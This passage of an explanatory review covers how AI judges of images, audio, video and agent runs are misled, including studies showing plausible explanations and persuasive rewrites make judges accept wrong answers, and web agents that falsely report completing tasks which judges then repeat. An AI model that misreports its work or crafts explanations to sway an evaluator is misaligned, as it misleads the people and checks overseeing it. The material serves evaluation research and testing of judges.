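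Khan and colleagues had people check the changes, which is safer but affects the miss rates in another way. The reviewers threw out errors they found too obvious, so the difficulty of the test depended on how strict they were. The 32% to 44% miss rates in plain single-answer scoring apply only to errors that these reviewers considered subtle.

A more basic limitation is that planted errors are not the mistakes models make on their own. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of how hallucination-detection benchmarks are built, warns that results on artificial errors may not carry over to natural ones. Natural errors are plausibly harder to catch. The model that changed strawberries to raspberries could presumably identify the strawberries easily. When a model mistakes one fruit for another by accident, the picture is more likely to be confusing, and the judge may make the same mistake.

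*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested planted errors and the model's own errors in a system that answers questions by querying a database. The system withheld 70% to 90% of answers with the kinds of planted error its AI judge was responsible for catching, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model itself had produced. The real gap may be different, because the system also withheld between a third and two-fifths of the unaltered correct answers in the planted-error test, and no images were involved.

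The natural mistakes that Cai and colleagues collected also seem harder to catch than planted ones. Their 14 judges accepted 57.6% of the wrong answers on average, even without explanations, compared with miss rates of 32% to 44% in plain single-answer scoring on FOCUS. The judges and the definitions of a miss were different, so the size of the gap means little. But a team that has real mistakes from the models it evaluates should test the judge on those as well and report both results.

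## Why a plausible explanation changes the verdict on a wrong answer

The 14 judges that accepted 57.6% of natural mistakes saw answers without explanations. In practice, models usually explain their answers, and the explanation supports the answer whether or not the image does. Cai and colleagues measured the effect of explanations by changing only the explanation and keeping the image, question and answer fixed. On average, judges rejected far fewer wrong answers when a plausible explanation came with them, an effect the researchers call plausibility capture.

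### The same answer with five kinds of explanation

Their benchmark, JUPE, has 250 questions. GPT-5.4 mini tried to answer 180 of them and got 84 right and 96 wrong. The other 70 are easy questions, for which the same model wrote wrong answers on purpose. In the main experiment, on the 180 questions, each judge sees an answer alone and also, in separate runs, with each of these:

- a plain justification, for which GPT-5.4 mini looks at the image, question and answer and explains why this is the answer
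- a chain of thought, the reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini wrote while answering the question
- a persuasive argument, which is the chain of thought rewritten to make a reader more likely to accept the answer (41 techniques, averaged together here)
- an empty explanation, a fixed paragraph about visual elements and contextual clues that would fit any picture
- a mismatched explanation, which is a chain of thought from another question in the same domain.

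One question is which country on a chart ends with the second-lowest GDP per capita. According to the plain justification for "Ethiopia", Pakistan's line is lowest at the right-hand edge and Ethiopia's is just above it. The mismatched explanation is about Tajikistan's disease burden.

### More wrong answers accepted, almost the same accuracy

The table gives averages over the 14 judges. The last column is calculated from the other two, using the 96 wrong and 84 right answers.

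| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | 58.4% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | 56.6% |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% | 56.5% |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% | 56.7% |
| Empty | 45.5% | 25.1% | 59.2% |
| Mismatched | 74.5% | 54.0% | 61.2% |

A chain of thought lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by 13.8 points, but overall accuracy fell by less than two points because the judges also rejected fewer right answers. The average judge accepted about 13 more of the 96 wrong answers and 10 more of the 84 right ones, a net loss of three or four correct verdicts out of 180. A team that tracked only accuracy would hardly notice the change. It might even prefer the mismatched explanations, which gave the highest accuracy even though judges who saw them rejected more than half of the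 right answers.

The explanations also led judges to reverse firm rejections. With an explanation, judges accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" without one, and called 23% of them "definitely correct". Some verdicts would have changed anyway, partly because the order of the four options varied between runs. But with an empty explanation, judges accepted only 10% of these answers and called only 7% "definitely correct".

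Some of the labels are probably wrong. Four people checked a sample of 59 sound questions, and the majority agreed with the official answer on 93% of them. Label errors affect the rates in the table, but they can't explain the differences between rows, because every row uses the same answers and labels.

### Discriminability and the decision criterion

A judge that accepts more answers may have become worse at telling right from wrong, or it may have lowered its standard for accepting an answer. Signal detection theory, a statistical model of yes-or-no decisions, separates these two possibilities. It assumes that the judge estimates how likely each answer is to be right and accepts every answer whose estimate is above some threshold. Right answers get higher estimates on average, but some wrong answers get higher estimates than some right ones.

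Two numbers describe such a judge:

discriminability d′ = z(correct rejection rate) − z(false rejection rate)

decision criterion c = ½ × [z(correct rejection rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Discriminability is the distance, in standard deviations, between the judge's average impressions of right and wrong answers. It is 0 for a judge that can't tell right answers from wrong ones. The criterion is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those two averages. A negative criterion means the judge is biased towards accepting answers.

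The average rates in the table give:

| | z(correct rejection rate) | z(false rejection rate) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | −0.192 | −0.729 | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| Chain of thought | −0.565 | −1.190 | 0.63 | −0.88 |

The threshold was already low, and the explanations lowered it by 0.42. Discriminability hardly changed and was poor throughout. Under the model's assumptions, a judge with a d′ of 0.54 would get a better impression from a right answer than from a wrong one about 65% of the time, compared with about 67% for a d′ of 0.63.

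Cai and colleagues calculate c and d′ for each judge and then average them, so their shifts are slightly different. With chains of thought, the criterion c falls by 0.45 and d′ rises by 0.09. With plain justifications, c falls by 0.39 and d′ rises by 0.04. Both shifts in c are clearly different from zero. The 95% confidence interval for the change in d′ with chains of thought runs from −0.10 to +0.31, so these explanations may have made judges somewhat better at telling right from wrong, or slightly worse.

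Judges of text can also be lenient without an added explanation. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), judges of feedback on students' programs recognised over 96% of the valid outputs but under 25% of the invalid ones. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) compared families of system prompts across 13 models and found that the choice of family affected the models' thresholds much more than their discriminability.

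If an explanation only shifts the judge's threshold for accepting an answer, a team could in principle compensate by accepting only answers rated "definitely correct". But that rule would be too strict for answers without explanations. A judge that receives both kinds of answer will favour models that give explanations, and its false acceptances can inflate those models' measured accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) analyses this problem.

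### Testing other causes

Extra text alone doesn't make judges lenient. They became slightly stricter with the empty explanation, though it isn't an entirely neutral control because it ends by claiming only "moderate confidence", which may have made some judges stricter. The mismatched explanations had a far larger effect and made all 14 judges stricter. The judges evidently respond to whether the explanation supports the particular answer.

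However, a text that supports its answer more strongly doesn't necessarily have a stronger effect. Cai and colleagues used a language model to estimate how strongly each text implied its answer. The plain justifications averaged 0.70 and the chains of thought 0.49, but the chains of thought lowered rejection slightly more.

Rhetoric made no difference on average. The persuasive arguments reduced the rejection of wrong answers by 12.5 points, and the plain justifications reduced it by 12.7. Across the 41 techniques, the amount of rhetoric did not correlate with the size of the drop. But every technique averaged below 3 on a five-point scale of rhetoric, so these results may not hold for heavy-handed persuasion.

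Judges might also rely on an explanation because they can't answer the question themselves. The 70 easy questions test this. When asked directly, the judges answered 93.2% of them correctly on average. They rejected about 84% of the deliberately wrong answers, but only about 77% when persuasive arguments were attached. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every question correctly, yet its rejection rate still fell by about six percentage points when the arguments were attached. Judges can therefore be misled about questions they can answer, as the earlier work on response anchoring also found.

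The drop on the easy questions is about half as large as on the main set. Part of the difference comes from the higher starting rate on the easy questions, and on the z scale the drop is about two thirds as large. Judges are probably more vulnerable when they can't answer the question themselves, but that doesn't fully explain the drop. The easy questions were paired only with wrong answers, so we can't tell from them whether the judges' threshold or discriminability changed.

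The effect is also not limited to one model's writing. When Gemini 3 Flash wrote the plain justifications for the same answers, rejection of wrong answers fell by 12.4 points.

The format of the answer mattered more. In the main test, the judge sees the answer and the explanation in separate fields. Cai and colleagues also tested six open models with the two joined into one response, explanation first. Explanations then raised the average rating of wrong answers by 20 to 23 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with about 14 when the fields were separate. Ordinary chatbot answers look more like the joined version, so the main results may understate the effect in everyday use.

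### When the image can't settle the question

The most useful tests for ambiguous evidence use damaged or missing images. The researchers repeated the experiment on nine judges with heavy JPEG compression and with random noise. Plain justifications reduced rejection of wrong answers by about 18 points in both cases, compared with 16 on clean images.

Compression and noise may not have made these pictures much harder to read, so this result may not show that explanations remain persuasive when a picture is hard to read. Without explanations, the gap between the rejection rates for wrong and right answers was 18.5 points on clean images, 20.0 on compressed ones and 18.9 on noisy ones. If the damage had hidden the relevant details, the gap should have shrunk. The test therefore doesn't cover images whose relevant details are unreadable, such as a receipt whose last digit nobody can read.

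The blank images do remove the evidence. The next table gives average rejection rates for the 11 judges that took this test.

| Image | Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | None | 42.6% | 25.9% |
| Real | Chain of thought | 25.0% | 11.0% |
| Blank | None | 59.9% | 54.3% |
| Blank | Chain of thought | 34.4% | 26.0% |

When the image was blank, the judges rejected more than half of the answers that came without an explanation. When the answers included a chain of thought, the judges accepted about two thirds of the wrong ones and three quarters of the right ones, although they had no picture to check them against. The chain of thought lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by 25.5 percentage points with the blank image, compared with 17.6 with the real image.

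Given a blank image and a chain of thought, Qwen3-VL-32B still rejected 81% of the wrong answers, while InternVL3.5-8B rejected only 8%. Since the judges couldn't abstain, some acceptances may have been guesses. Even so, a team can't assume that its judge will become cautious when evidence is missing, because the judge may rely on the answer's description of the evidence instead.

### A red box around the wrong object

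Explanations can also include marks on the image. In a separate test, Cai and colleagues paired each of 120 questions about objects in everyday scenes with a right and a wrong answer. The wrong answer named another object in the picture. In one condition, they added a red box around the named object and described the box in the prompt as the candidate's visual evidence.

| What the judge sees | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
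|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 73.0% | 13.7% |
| Answer and plain justification | 57.5% | 4.0% |
| Answer, plain justification and red box | 50.3% | 3.6% |

The box correctly surrounds the object the answer names, but that doesn't show that the object answers the question. Suppose the question asks what is on the chair, and the answer is "a bag" when the bag is on the floor. A box around the bag proves only that there is a bag. Yet adding the box made nine of the 12 judges reject wrong answers even less often.

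The other three, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected slightly more wrong answers when the justification came with a box than when it came alone. No condition had a box without a justification, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of the box by itself. The results do show that a highlighted region isn't necessarily a safeguard. A judge has to check both that the marked object exists and that it satisfies the question.

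### When judges should listen to an explanation

An explanation can be useful evidence, since it may point the judge to the right bar on a chart or to a detail it had overlooked. With chains of thought, judges wrongly rejected 11.7% of right answers, compared with 23.3% without them. A team whose models are usually right might welcome that reduction.

The effect of explanations on overall accuracy depends on the share of wrong answers. If the average rates stay the same, explanations raise accuracy whenever fewer than about 46% of the answers are wrong. When 10% are wrong, accuracy rises from 73% to 82%, mostly because the judge accepts more answers in a set where most are right. A judge that accepted every answer in that set would score 90%.

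If judges were using the explanations to check the picture, they should accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, which would raise discriminability (d′). Cai and colleagues found no clear rise on average, though individual judges may differ. With chains of thought, Gemma 3 27B's d′ rose by 0.66, while GPT-5.4's fell by 0.16. Both figures are imprecise because each comes from only 180 answers.

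The plain justifications also deserve less trust than they seem to. GPT-5.4 mini had to justify whatever answer it was given, right or wrong, so the existence of a justification is no evidence for the answer. Its claims can be evidence only after the judge has compared them with the image. A chain of thought may carry more information, since a model that answers correctly may also reason more clearly.

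A team can reasonably let a judge read explanations, particularly if false rejections cause serious problems, as long as it tracks how often the judge rejects correct answers and how often it rejects wrong ones.

### Long reasoning chains mislead text judges too

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) reports a similar comparison without images. A model answered questions and wrote out its reasoning, and judges assessed each answer with and without that reasoning. The judges replied "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, so "uncertain" is a milder verdict than a rejection in JUPE.

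The table covers 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. "Uncertain" counts as a rejection. The rates and discriminability are calculated from the published results. In each cell, the first figure is for the answer alone and the second is for the answer with its reasoning.

| Who wrote the answers | Judge | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
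| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 50% → 14% | 16% → 4% | 1.02 → 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55% → 77% | 9% → 25% | 1.49 → 1.40 |
| Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% → 92% | 9% → 44% | 1.88 → 1.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-8B | 77% → 9% | 26% → 2% | 1.39 → 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 82% → 6% | 22% → 2% | 1.71 → 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88% → 37% | 8% → 22% | 2.59 → 0.42 |

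When Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, seeing its reasoning made the weak judge much more lenient and the two strong judges stricter. Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can use reasoning to find errors, but discriminability didn't rise for either strong judge. Claude's agreement with the correct labels rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, but 77% of these answers were wrong, so a stricter judge would score higher even if it were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The strong judges may have found real errors in the reasoning, but they also rejected many correct answers.

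The reasoning of the stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, misled all three judges in the table. Claude accepted 12% of DeepSeek's wrong answers without the reasoning and 63% with it. Unlike in JUPE, the judges also became much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. One possible reason is that these questions test factual recall and the judges had nothing to check the answers against, whereas JUPE's judges had the image. This decline was measured on a single dataset. A second test used school mathematics, but over 95% of DeepSeek's answers there were right, which left too few wrong ones for a useful comparison.

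In another experiment, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as the length of the Earth's orbit, into Qwen3-8B's reasoning. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% when the statements came at the beginning, and to 39.2% when they came at the end. Judges therefore respond to how smoothly the reasoning reads. Replacing the true statements with false ones lowered acceptance further for most judges, but adding more false statements didn't consistently lower it further.

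Explanations can therefore push verdicts in either direction. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) hypothesizes that longer records of a system's work make AI overseers more likely to reject it, because each added step gives them more to verify. Claude's stricter verdicts on Qwen3-8B's answers fit that hypothesis. Mistaken rejections also matter, since a right answer can come with faulty reasoning, and a judge whose only task is to assess the final answer should still accept it.

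### Which judges resisted, and which models remain untested

JUPE's average drop of 12.7 to 13.8 points comes mainly from the eight open models, which have 2 to 32 billion parameters. The table shows rejection rates for the six proprietary judges and the average for each group.

| Judge | No explanation: wrong answers | Right answers | Plain: wrong answers | Right answers | Chain of thought: wrong answers | Right answers |
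|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% | 9.5% | 67.7% | 10.7% | 63.5% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.6% | 6.1% | 33.0% | 7.1% | 30.2% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41.1% | 13.3% | 35.4% | 9.6% | 28.1% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 9.5% | 27.1% | 8.3% | 27.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17.7% | 7.1% | 13.5% | 4.8% | 13.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.1% | 22.6% | 38.5% | 16.7% | 34.4% | 21.4% |
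| Average of six proprietary judges | 37.4% | 11.3% | 35.9% | 9.5% | 32.8% | 10.1% |
| Average of eight open judges | 46.1% | 32.3% | 25.0% | 14.9% | 25.4% | 12.8% |

A plain justification lowered the proprietary judges' scores by only 1.5 points on average, partly because two of the judges' scores rose. GPT-5.4 mini was judging its own mistakes and accepted 82% of them even without an explanation, so its score could not fall much further.

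Gemini 3.1 Pro became slightly stricter with every kind of added text. Its criterion rose by about the same amount with the empty explanation as with the plausible ones, so it seems to react to the presence of text rather than the support it offers. GPT-5.6 Luna's criterion also changed little, but its discriminability rose by 0.50 with plain justifications and by 0.29 with the empty explanation. The empty explanation contains nothing that could help, so part of the gain may be chance.

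On the 120 questions about everyday scenes, Luna rejected 70.8% of the wrong answers that came with a plain justification, down from 75.0%. The difference is only five answers, which is weak evidence that Luna is vulnerable, but its resistance on the main set may not carry over to these questions.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's result may also be partly due to its settings. Cai and colleagues ran each proprietary judge at its lowest available reasoning level, which was none for the GPT models, minimal for the other Gemini models, and one step above minimal for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When they asked six open models to reason in writing before choosing a label, explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers by 10 to 12 points, compared with about 14 without the reasoning. Reasoning is therefore unlikely to remove the effect in small models, though it could matter more in large ones.

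JUPE didn't test GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon or any Claude model. The nearest evidence for Claude models is Claude Sonnet 4.5's results on text, which went in opposite directions depending on who wrote the reasoning. A team that plans to use one of these models as a judge would have to run the comparison itself, at the reasoning level it will use in practice. It should collect several hundred real mistakes, because with JUPE's 96 wrong answers, a four-point change in a single judge is only four verdicts.

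## Judging audio, video and the actions of computer-using agents

JUPE and FOCUS use still images, which a judge receives whole. A recording or computer session unfolds over time, and the judge may receive only part of it, such as a transcript, a few frames or the last screenshots. The judge can then approve a wrong answer without having received the evidence against it. The best controlled tests of this problem use audio.

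### Audio: what a transcript leaves out

Suppose a caller tells a voice assistant "that's just great". The right reply depends on whether the caller sounds pleased or furious, and the transcript is the same either way.

Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, built a test from cases like this. They took 189 sentences that don't reveal the speaker's mood, had a speech synthesiser read each one in two contrasting emotions, and generated a fitting reply to each version. The judge hears one version and picks between the two replies. Each reply fits only one version, so a judge that uses only the words scores 50%. In a second format, the judge hears both versions and matches them to the replies. The table gives accuracies when the judge was prompted to attend to emotion and tone.

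| Judge | One version | Both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.3% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.1% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4o | 53.8% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 47.1% | 54.1% |

Gemini 3 Pro can evidently tell the tones apart, but it uses this ability poorly in ordinary judging. Without the reminder about tone, it scored only 55.2% with one version.

Two recordings contain more information than one, so a judge should score higher with both. Under the signal detection model used for JUPE, a judge that scores 91% with both should score about 83% with one, provided it has no prior bias towards either reply. Gemini 3 Pro scored well below that, perhaps because it often favoured one reply whatever the tone. Miller and colleagues reject this explanation because they found the two replies similar in quality. But in at least half of the pairs, the language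 model that rated the replies put them at least one point apart on a five-point relevance scale, which seems enough to bias a judge.

The researchers also asked each judge to name the speaker's emotion and, separately, to choose a reply when the prompt stated the emotion in words. Gemini 3 Pro still gave the wrong verdict on 26% of the items where it passed both checks. This resembles response anchoring in image judges, although a judge can pass the second check half the time by guessing. GPT-4o more often failed to recognise the emotion, so a better judging prompt would probably help it less.

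Longer conversations were even harder. The user becomes frustrated at one of two points, and the right reply addresses the failure that caused the frustration. No judge scored above 54.5% when it heard one version, while human annotators scored 88% to 92% on a sample. The speech was synthetic, but the judges failed in much the same ways on human recordings of the single-sentence test.

Developers sometimes give an audio judge extra text to help it, such as the output of an emotion classifier. Park, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, tested what happens when that text is wrong. They gave six judges 240 acted clips covering eight emotions. Gemini 3 Flash named the right emotion for 47% of the clips from the audio alone, but for only 10% when the input also contained a wrong label. GPT-Audio fell from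 29% to zero. Audio Flamingo 3 was the most accurate from audio alone, at 68%, but fell to 38% with the wrong label.

Placement mattered too. GPT-Audio repeated a wrong emotion label 45% of the time when the label came after the question, and 99% of the time when it appeared as a hint in the grading rubric. But Gemini never repeated the wrong language labels it was given. Judges therefore seem to rely on a label mainly when they can't identify the property from the sound. That makes an unreliable classifier most dangerous on ambiguous recordings, which it is also most likely to mislabel.

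### Louder and richer speech, and what correlations hide

Judges of speech quality have something like informativeness bias. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, compared pairs of spoken sentences with the same meaning, one of them worded more richly. Five pairwise judges preferred the richer version 71% of the time, compared with 55% for human listeners, with ties counted as half. Padding the plainer clip with silence or repeating its words didn't make the judges prefer it, so length alone doesn't explain the result. The judges also slightly preferred happy speech to neutral, while listeners preferred neutral.

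All five judges favoured a clip made 6 decibels louder, but listeners did so at least as often (61%, against 58% for the judges). Turning up the volume doesn't improve the speech, so human preference is a poor guide here. Teams should equalise loudness before comparing clips. The listeners heard only 12 to 18 pairs for each comparison, so the smaller differences between them and the judges are uncertain.

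These preferences were much clearer when the judge compared two clips than when it scored one at a time. The judges' written explanations rarely mentioned the feature that had changed the verdict, so reading them would not have exposed the problem.

AI judges look far more reliable when measured by correlation with human ratings. In *AudioJudge* (2025), Manakul, Gan and colleagues used audio models to rank voice systems. The rankings correlated with human ones at up to 0.93 when people had rated only the content of the replies, and at up to 0.91 when tone and sound quality also counted, though the second figure comes from only 13 systems.

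The same study found serious weaknesses on individual clips. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o-Audio correctly judged whether two clips had the same speaker 61.5% of the time, compared with 83.0% for people. It picked the faster of two clips 46.9% of the time, which is no better than guessing, compared with 77.8% for people. Providing a correct transcript lowered the model's accuracy on both tasks. Joining the clips into one recording and adding four worked examples raised its accuracy to 70.0% on speaker identity, but only to 55.3% on speed.

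Errors on single clips can cancel out in a ranking if they don't favour any particular system. A judge may therefore be good enough to rank systems but not to produce preference labels, where every verdict counts.

The order of the clips can also strongly affect an audio judge's verdict. *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026) found this position bias in every audio judge it tested. The accuracy of SpeechJudge, a model trained to assess naturalness, differed by 29.4 points on average depending on whether the correct clip came first or second.

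GPT-4o-Audio kept most of its verdicts on spoken content even when Manakul and colleagues added noise almost as strong as the speech. The model may still have recognized the words correctly, but the experiment didn't test whether it could detect when speech was too noisy for it to make out.

None of the tests described here requires a judge to tell apart people who talk over each other. A judge of meeting recordings has to identify who said what, and a transcript that assigns a sentence to the wrong person could mislead it in the same way as a wrong emotion label. A team can build a test by mixing two recordings of known speakers, then giving the judge two answers that differ only in which speaker they credit with a remark.

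### Video: events between the frames

A video judge often receives a sample of frames instead of the whole video. If it gets 32 evenly spaced frames from a four-minute clip, it sees one every 7.5 seconds, and a two-second event has only a 27% chance of appearing in any of them. When an answer mentions that a man drops his keys, the judge may not see this happen, whether the answer is right or wrong. The event's absence from the frames is therefore ambiguous evidence, even though the full video is clear. The prompt should state how far apart the frames are, and the judge needs a way to report that they don't show whether the answer is right.

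A judge of video also has to use the order of the frames, because someone putting a parcel into a car and someone taking it out can produce nearly the same frames.

Public benchmarks don't isolate these abilities. *VideoRewardBench* (2025) consists of preference pairs about videos, covering perception, knowledge, reasoning and safety. It was meant to fill gaps in earlier collections such as JudgeAnything, which had few video questions. *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026) criticises VideoRewardBench because its answers average only 104 tokens (word fragments) and contain no written reasoning. It also objects that the judge compares each pair only once, which lets position bias affect the result. In the newer benchmark, answers average 1,143 tokens and include long reasoning, and the final verdict is a majority vote.

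In JUPE, including reasoning in the answers made image judges accept more wrong ones. So a judge that does well on short video answers may do worse when a model explains itself at length.

Both video benchmarks measure agreement with preference labels, so their evidence is correlational. A judge could score well by catching answers that mention objects absent from every frame, while ignoring the order of events. A controlled test would give the judge two answers that differ only in which of two events came first, then swap the two segments of the video. The judge should then reverse its preference. For brief events, a tester can shift all the sampled frames by half the sampling interval. If the verdict changes, it depended on which moments were sampled.

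### Agents: the closing report and the screen

A computer-using agent reads the screen, writes some reasoning, clicks or types, and repeats this until it stops. The judge gets the task, a record of these steps and usually one or more screenshots. It has to check the final state, for example whether the agent paid for an item or left it in the cart. Some tasks also require checking earlier steps, since a receipt doesn't show that the product was the cheapest available.

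Many agents finish by stating that they have done the task. A judge can easily match this statement to the instruction because both use the same words, while the evidence that the task failed may be one small detail on a crowded page.

In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 runs by web agents and had experts label each as a success or a failure. In one run, the agent was supposed to filter a list by an ID number. It failed several times, then wrote that it had succeeded, and the AI judge repeated the claim. In another, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put the box in the cart, but the judge wrote that it had bought the cereal.

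These are individual examples, so they don't show how often an agent's account causes the error. Another result suggests that judges rely heavily on that account. When GPT-4o mini received the final screenshot, 64.5% of the runs it accepted were real successes. With neither the screenshot nor a text version of the page, the figure was still 60.7%. This small difference may understate how many judgments changed, because corrections and new mistakes can partly cancel out, as in image-removal tests.

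None of the 12 judges reached 70% precision, the share of accepted runs that had actually succeeded, so more than 30% of the runs each judge accepted were failures. The false acceptance rate is instead the share of failed runs that a judge accepts (100% minus the correct rejection rate). The most precise judge accepted 83.1% of the real successes, and 69.8% of its acceptances were correct. If 30% of all runs had succeeded, its false acceptance rate would be only about 15%. Precision is more useful for a team that wants to train on accepted runs.

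The errors can also change which agent looks best. On WebArena, a set of web tasks, experts gave the GPT-4o agent a success rate of 42.3% and the Qwen2.5-VL agent 33.3%. A GPT-4o judge gave them 50.0% and 52.6%, reversing their order.

### Agreement bias

In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) call a judge's tendency to approve an agent's flawed behaviour "agreement bias". They tested judges on about 1,300 runs of web and desktop tasks. Each judge saw the full sequence of screenshots and actions and chose between success, partial success and failure. Only "success" counted as acceptance. The last two columns below give discriminability (d′) and the decision criterion (c), calculated as for JUPE.

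| Judge | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 66% | 4% | 1.34 | −1.08 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60% | 4% | 1.50 | −1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 6% | 1.68 | −0.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 10% | 1.64 | −0.46 |
| GPT-5, with thinking | 22% | 14% | 1.85 | −0.15 |

The most lenient judges can tell successes from failures moderately well, but they accept far too many failures as successes. Much of the gap between them and GPT-5 comes from where they set the threshold for success.

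The researchers left text written by the agents out of the judges' input, so the closing report can't be the only cause of the bias. They found that the judges' reasoning often justified whatever the agent had done. The bias was worse for runs by stronger agents, whose failures presumably look more like successes.

Taking a majority vote over repeated judgments barely helped. On VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks that require vision, it raised the correct rejection rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 47% to 48%. A vote returns the most common verdict, which wasn't reliably the right one on failed runs. Restricting the judge to "success" or "failure" lowered the rate to 36%, so a middle option is worth keeping.

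The correct labels in this study came from scripts that check the final state, not from people. If a script is too strict and rejects a real success, a judge that accepts the run looks lenient. Lù and colleagues found that the official scripts for their web tasks recognised only 55.9% of the runs that experts considered successful. Andrade and colleagues corrected many faults in the VisualWebArena scripts, and the corrected versions agreed almost perfectly with human labels on a separate set of runs, so overly strict scripts probably explain little of the bias there. Other scripts were too lenient and passed an agent that bought the first search result when asked for the cheapest product. A judge that rejected such a run because the agent hadn't checked would be marked wrong.

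The bias also makes a judge less useful as a supervisor. When a judge monitored a web agent and gave it feedback during the task, the agent's success rate rose only from 45% to 46%. When a robot had to assemble a stand and hang a tool on it, supervision lowered the rate of full completion from 24% to 16%. The researchers' two-step remedy improved both results but did not eliminate the bias.

A tester can measure how much an agent's final message influences the judge by keeping the screenshots and actions of a failed run fixed and changing only that message. In one version the agent claims success, in another it admits failure, and in a third it gives no final message. If the judge accepts the first version more often than the third, the claim is influencing its verdict.

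### When the picture and the sound disagree

A video judge may also face two kinds of evidence that conflict. The closest experiment tested models that answer questions rather than judges. In *Tri-PvP* (2026), Piao, Chen and colleagues gave five models an image, a sound and a sentence that each indicated a different thing, such as a different animal, and asked what was present. The models had no reason to trust one source over the others, so the researchers treated pointing out the conflict as the right response.

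The models mostly followed the image, which was the most common basis for the answer in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and evidence type. The sound was the least common basis in 18. Speech had more influence than other sounds. When the image was a photograph, Gemma 4 followed a recording such as a cat's meow 0.9% of the time and a spoken statement such as "a cat is involved here" 25.4% of the time. Models pointed out the conflict most often when the image contained a written statement and the audio a spoken one, though the rate ranged from 1.5% for Qwen3-Omni to 60.1% for Qwen2.5-Omni.

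A judge with the same habits would follow the picture and miss errors about the soundtrack. But the results may not apply to judging, because the models in this experiment usually followed the image over a written sentence, whereas image judges often accept a written answer that the image contradicts. A team can test its own judge with videos in which only the sound disproves an answer, such as one where a glass breaks off camera. The judge should reject the answer "nothing breaks" with the original soundtrack and stop rejecting it once the tester removes the crash.

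## Making the judge check the evidence before it decides

A judge may perceive a breaking glass or a black laptop correctly and still ignore it in the verdict. Several training-free methods try to prevent this by making the judge write something down or look again before it decides. They differ mainly in whether the judge reads the candidate answers before or after this step.

### Describing the image or answering the question first

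One possible remedy is to have the judge caption the image, then judge with that caption in the prompt. Another is to have it answer the question itself before seeing the candidates, then compare them with its own answer. In the park-bench case, the judge switched to the honest answer when it answered first.

Neither remedy changes accuracy much over a whole benchmark. Zou and colleagues tried both with eight judges on two benchmarks. Captioning changed accuracy by between −1.8 and +1.5 points, and answering first changed it by between −2.9 and +1.9 points.

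The judge writes its own answer and the caption without seeing which details the candidates mention. In one case, it rejected an answer that correctly gave the position of a sign. Its own answer had left the sign out, so it treated the detail as invented. With captions, the judge tended to make the opposite error and accept details it couldn't check because the caption didn't cover them.

GPT-4o's results on the *MLLM-as-a-Judge* pairs show both a benefit and a drawback of having the judge answer first. In misleading pairs, the worse answer is more detailed. Informativeness bias is the gap between the two accuracies.

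| GPT-4o's method | Overall | Better answer is more detailed | Misleading pairs | Informativeness bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judging | 66.5% | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 |
| Answering first | 65.1% | 80.7% | 31.8% | 48.9 |
| BIRCH | 75.8% | 90.1% | 45.3% | 44.8 |

Answering first raised accuracy by 5.5 points on misleading pairs and lowered it by 4.6 points on the others. Overall accuracy fell because only 32% of these pairs are misleading. With the same gains and losses, it would rise if more than about 46% were misleading. A team whose models often invent details might therefore benefit from having the judge answer first, even though this lowered overall accuracy on the benchmark.

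### BIRCH: correcting the answers, then comparing them

BIRCH, the method that Zou and colleagues propose, avoids the missing-detail problem by building the reference out of the candidates themselves.

1. The judge checks each candidate against the image and corrects it. In one example, an answer calls an aircraft a Boeing 747. The judge changes this to "a commercial airliner" and notes that it can't confirm the exact model.
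2. It merges the corrected answers into one reference.
3. It compares the original candidates with that reference and picks the better one.

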